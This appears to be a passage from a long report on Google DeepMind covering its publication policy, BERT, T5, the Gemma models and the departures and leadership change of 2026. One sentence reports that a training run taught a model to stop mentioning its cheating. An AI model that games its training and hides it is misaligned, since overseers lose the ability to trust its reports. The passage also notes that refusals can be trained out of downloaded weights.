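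Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that the changes stopped researchers from wasting time on papers that would never be approved, and that the laboratory still published hundreds a year. But in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, doubted that Google would release something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules.

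The number of papers has not fallen. Google had more than 120 at ICML, another leading conference, in 2023 (Google Research, *Google at ICML 2023*, 2023) and more than 130 in 2026 (Google Research, *Google at ICML 2026*, 2026). But ICML accepted about 1,830 papers in 2023 and, according to Paper Digest's *ICML 2026 Papers & Highlights* (2026), more than 6,500 in 2026, so Google's share fell from about 7% to about 2%.

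Most of that fall comes from the growth of the conference. Other companies have also become less prominent. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has declined since a peak between 2018 and 2021.

Counting papers is a poor way to judge the new policy, because a hundred papers on minor topics can't replace one that explains how Gemini works. Google's 2017 paper on the transformer gave its exact dimensions, training time and code, while the company's reports on Gemini omit even the number of weights. The safety researchers seem to have kept more freedom to publish. Several of their results embarrassed Google or disappointed their own team, including the finding that a training run taught a model to stop mentioning its cheating.

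### BERT and T5

Google used to release some of its best language models along with the papers. In October 2018, Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google published BERT, a transformer that learned by filling in blanks. BERT could use the words on both sides of a blank, while an ordinary language model uses only the words before the one it predicts. In "She sat on the bank and watched the boats", the useful clue to "bank" comes after it.

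For every 1,000 tokens of training text, the researchers picked about 150 for BERT to predict. They replaced 120 of these with a blank and 15 with a random token, and left 15 unchanged. Real sentences don't contain blanks, so a network trained only to fill them in might have learned too little about ordinary words. The random tokens weren't marked, so BERT had to keep track of every visible word. The researchers also trained it to predict whether one passage really followed another. The training text was English Wikipedia and a collection of books, 3.3 billion words in all.

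Anyone could then adapt BERT to a task such as sorting reviews into good and bad by adding one small layer and training the model on labelled examples, usually for an hour or less on a single Google cloud TPU. The large version had 340 million weights and raised the best score on GLUE, a set of language tests, by 7.7 points to 80.5. A year later, Google was using BERT in about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. It helped Google interpret small words that earlier software tended to ignore, such as "for someone" in a question about collecting another person's prescription.

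BERT analysed text well but was not designed to generate it. In October 2019, Colin Raffel, Noam Shazeer and colleagues published T5, which handled every task by generating text. For example, when a user put "translate English to German" before a sentence, T5 wrote the translation. The same network could also summarise an article or classify a review by writing a word such as "positive".

T5 also trained on gaps, but each gap could hide several words. From "The ferry leaves from the north pier at noon", the researchers might produce:

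- Input: The ferry (gap 1) north pier (gap 2)
- Answer: (gap 1) leaves from the (gap 2) at noon

T5 had to write only the missing pieces, which took less computation than rewriting the whole sentence. The largest version had 11 billion weights, about 32 times as many as BERT, and trained on roughly a trillion tokens of cleaned web pages. It scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE; people scored 89.8 on SuperGLUE.

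Google let anyone download and modify both models, but not LaMDA or PaLM, the larger models that followed. By the time it again released general language models for download in 2024, Meta had published its Llama models, and Mistral, a French company co-founded by a former DeepMind researcher, had published models of its own.

### Gemma

Gemma is Google DeepMind's family of open-weight models. They are much smaller than the main Gemini models but use some of the same research.

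| Version | First release | Sizes, in billions of weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | February 2024 | 2 and 7 | Google's own terms |
| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | 2, 9 and 27 | Google's own terms |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 1, 4, 12 and 27 | Google's own terms |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | "Effective" 2 and 4, plus 12, 26 and 31 | Apache 2.0 |

The "effective" sizes leave out large look-up tables that need little computation. In June, Google added the 12-billion-parameter model, which is meant for laptops (Lacombe and Martins, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*). Gemma 4 reads text and images, accepts up to 256,000 tokens and supports more than 140 languages, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*.

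Google trained Gemma 3 and the smaller Gemma 2 models by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's predictions. In ordinary training, a small model given "The capital of France is" learns only that the next word was "Paris". The larger model might assign probabilities of 92% to "Paris", 4% to "a" and 2% to "located", and the small model learns to match the whole list. The small model gets more information from each example, and Google can pass on some of the larger model's ability without releasing the larger model's weights.

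Gemma's early terms banned a list of harmful uses and let Google restrict anyone who broke them. Gemma 4 uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and sell the model for any purpose if they keep the legal notices. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* says this gives developers full control of their models. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, called the release under Apache 2.0 "a huge milestone", according to The Next Web (2026).

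The change also removed another of Google's written limits on what people may do with its AI. The practical loss is probably small, because Google couldn't see what people did with a downloaded model and criminals ignore licences. But some law-abiding companies may have avoided Gemma because Google could enforce the old terms against them. The Chinese company Alibaba had adopted Apache 2.0 for its Qwen 3 models a year earlier.

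Hassabis called Gemma 4 the best open models in the world "for their respective sizes". The qualification matters because the best Chinese open-weight models are stronger, though much larger. The largest Gemma has 31 billion weights and needs about 62 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, which fits on one high-end chip. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion weights and needs about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte each. A hospital that wants to keep records on its own computers might reasonably choose Gemma, while a company that has a rack of chips and wants the most capable open model would choose a Chinese one.

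Gemma had reached 400 million downloads by April 2026 (Google, *Gemma 4*) and a billion by August (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026, *Inside the Gemmaverse*). The number of users may be far lower, because many downloads may come from automated systems that fetch the same model repeatedly. Still, people had made more than 100,000 variants by April. Google DeepMind also makes variants, such as CellGemma, an open model based on Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs (Razzaq, December 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*).

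Google has good commercial reasons to give away Gemma and keep Gemini proprietary. It sells access to Gemini, and if it released the model, competitors could run it on their own computers for less. Giving away Gemma loses Google few of those sales, and developers who start with it may later pay for Gemini or for Google's cloud.

Safety is another reason to keep weights private. Google can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded, and anyone who has them can train away the model's refusals. This reason is weaker when someone else has released an equally capable model. In August 2026, Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis told Nolan that one or two Chinese laboratories had models ahead of the strongest one Google had released. By then, keeping Gemini's weights private probably did more to protect Google's revenue than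 the public.

### Where the transformer's inventors went

The transformer paper's eight authors had all left Google by 2023. PYMNTS's *End of an Era at Google DeepMind* reports that Llion Jones was the last to leave.

| Author | After leaving Google |
|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | Co-founded NEAR, a blockchain company |
| Aidan Gomez | Co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses |
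| Łukasz Kaiser | Joined OpenAI |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Co-founded Inceptive, which designs RNA medicines |
| Noam Shazeer | Co-founded Character.AI, returned to Google in 2024, joined OpenAI in 2026 |
| Ashish Vaswani | Co-founded Adept, then Essential AI, whose team Nvidia hired in 2026 |
| Niki Parmar | Co-founded Adept and Essential AI with Vaswani, then joined Anthropic |
| Llion Jones | Co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo |

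Seven of the eight researchers who wrote "Attention Is All You Need" started companies. Google had published the transformer, so they didn't need its permission to use the idea, and they understood it better than almost anyone else. The 2023 publication policy came too late to affect them.

In August 2024 Google brought back one of them, Shazeer, by licensing the technology of Character.AI, the chatbot company he and Daniel De Freitas had started when Google wouldn't release LaMDA. De Freitas also returned, with about 30 of the company's 130 employees. Axios puts the payment at more than $2 billion in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), and press reports at the time said $2.7 billion.

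Google bought a non-exclusive licence from Character.AI and hired the people it wanted, rather than acquiring the whole company, which competition regulators might have reviewed first. Character.AI's investors received a payout, and the company carried on without its founders. Microsoft had made a similar arrangement with Inflection five months earlier, when it hired Mustafa Suleyman to run its consumer AI business.

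Shazeer became one of three technical leads for Gemini, with Dean and Oriol Vinyals. He stayed for less than two years.

### Non-competes and new laboratories

In California, where much of Google DeepMind works, almost all non-compete agreements are void, so a researcher can join a rival immediately after leaving. English courts will enforce them if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of the laboratory's London staff had to wait six months before joining a competitor, and some senior researchers a year, usually on full pay.

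Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that employees contacted him every week in despair, asking how to escape these terms. (He is not the De Freitas who built Google's chatbot.) Google said its contracts were in line with the market and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

A paid break is more comfortable than most restrictions on employees, but a year is a long time in a field where a leading model may be out of date in months. A researcher who joins a competitor after waiting six months brings knowledge that has already lost some of its value, much like the contents of a strategic paper that Google has held for six months. The wait may also deter people from leaving, because a job offer can disappear in the meantime.

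Former staff have founded laboratories despite non-competes. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised about $1 billion in 2026 to build systems that learn from experience instead of human text. Ioannis Antonoglou, another AlphaGo researcher, co-founded Reflection AI, which works on open-weight models. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had used AI at Google DeepMind to search for new materials, co-founded Periodic Labs to combine AI with automated experiments.

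### The departures of 2026

In June 2026, Shazeer announced that he was joining OpenAI. Two days later, John Jumper, who had shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, said he was leaving for Anthropic. Two others who had worked on AlphaFold, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic.

Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because competitors were offering a lot of money, because they were frustrated at falling behind, and, in some cases, because they wanted shares in a laboratory before it went public. Anthropic shares priced on the terms of Google's April investment could have roughly quadrupled in value by the stock market listing in November, though less after allowing for newly issued shares. Alphabet was already worth trillions and could hardly offer the same growth, so it gave some staff large retention bonuses instead.

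Shazeer was already very rich, so money doesn't explain everything. According to Axios, top researchers also consider access to computing power, a company's chances of leading the field and whether its leaders would use that power responsibly. Many in the industry expected AI to start improving itself soon, which made it seem urgent to be at the right company.

Working conditions had worsened as well. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said constant "crunch time" burns people out. Google replied that the field was intensely competitive and that many of its researchers had publicly said they were excited about their work.

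In July, the Financial Times reported that Google had moved most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors to other work within the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Reassigning people after a project succeeds is normal, and DeepMind's strike teams had always been temporary, but scientists who had come for biology had less reason to stay if their new work was mostly on Gemini.

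The largest single loss came on 5 August, when Dean left with Vinyals, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le, Google Brain's first intern, to found Discovery Loop. Google had now lost all three technical leads it had put in charge of Gemini in 2024.

Discovery Loop aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, according to Dean's announcement, which is reproduced in Jacobs's *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*. Jacobs's firm, Radical Ventures, co-led the investment. Alphabet is a founding investor, so, as with Anthropic, it stands to profit from the work of people who left Google. It will also supply cloud computing, and Pichai said the two companies would work together on software for machine learning.

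The company is a public benefit corporation, an American legal form whose directors must balance profit for shareholders against a stated public purpose. The form lets directors put the public first but rarely forces them to, because normally only shareholders can sue. Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company left room for decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest, Nolan reports. DeepMind's founders had wanted that freedom for years, and Dean got it by resigning. Discovery Loop's goal is also sensitive, since Google DeepMind's safety framework treats the automation of AI research as a potentially severe risk. The framework governs only Google's models, so it doesn't cover Discovery Loop's, even though Google owns a stake in the company.

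### 5 August 2026

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive on the same day. A Google spokesperson said the two moves were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

Pichai and Hassabis, in their messages to staff, presented the change as a division of labour that would free Hassabis to concentrate on AGI. Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been spending a lot of time on outside engagements, and that the two had long discussed such a role. Hassabis also wanted more time for drug discovery at Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini, frontier research, and the app and developer teams. Neither attributed the change to the delayed models, though Pichai said that Google had to "accelerate all this work".

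Alphabet's shares fell by 4% or 5% that day. Peter Liu, a former Google researcher who had helped create T5, wrote in a post he later deleted that Gemini's leaders had left and more people would follow. Rohan Anil, another former Google engineer, said it was "so over". Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription company Every, gave a more specific explanation. He argued that Google needed to catch up in coding, while Hassabis cared more about other research, such as world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change.

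There is good evidence that the handover was gradual. In June 2025, Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect and a senior vice president reporting directly to him, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). By the 2026 change of leadership, Kavukcuoglu had therefore been able to report to Pichai without going through Hassabis for 14 months. Hassabis wrote that Gemini had been in Kavukcuoglu's hands "for a while". People familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti that he had struggled to find satisfaction as a technology executive. One engineer told Nolan that Sergey Brin was very hands-on but that Hassabis never walked around the area where people worked on Gemini. Google said Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California.

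The official account and the critical one can both be largely true. A company may plan a change for a year and then make it sooner because its main product is late. One of Nolan's engineers thought this might have happened, and said Google usually responded to a failing project with a huge reorganisation.

Employees also disagreed with Google about how the change affected the laboratory. Hassabis had been chief executive of Google DeepMind in London. Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president in Mountain View, California, and nobody now holds the title of chief executive. Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving to California and that the laboratory was losing some of its separateness. Constantin (2026) takes the same view in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*. Google denied both claims, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London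 and that the laboratory would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

Titles matter less than who decides on computing power, hiring and releases. A man in California who answers to Pichai now makes those decisions, so the engineers seem to be right about the direction, even if the London office keeps all its staff. Bonk (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* that the post of chair is new for the laboratory. Google has described it only as advisory.

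The gloomiest predictions about Gemini were wrong, at least in the short term. In August, Albergotti estimated that Google's models were about six months behind the leaders in coding. Gemini 4 had closed that gap by late November. Kavukcuoglu deserves some of the credit, but Gemini 4 was already in training before Hassabis stepped down and Dean and Vinyals left. The first models built entirely without them will be a better test of how much Google lost.
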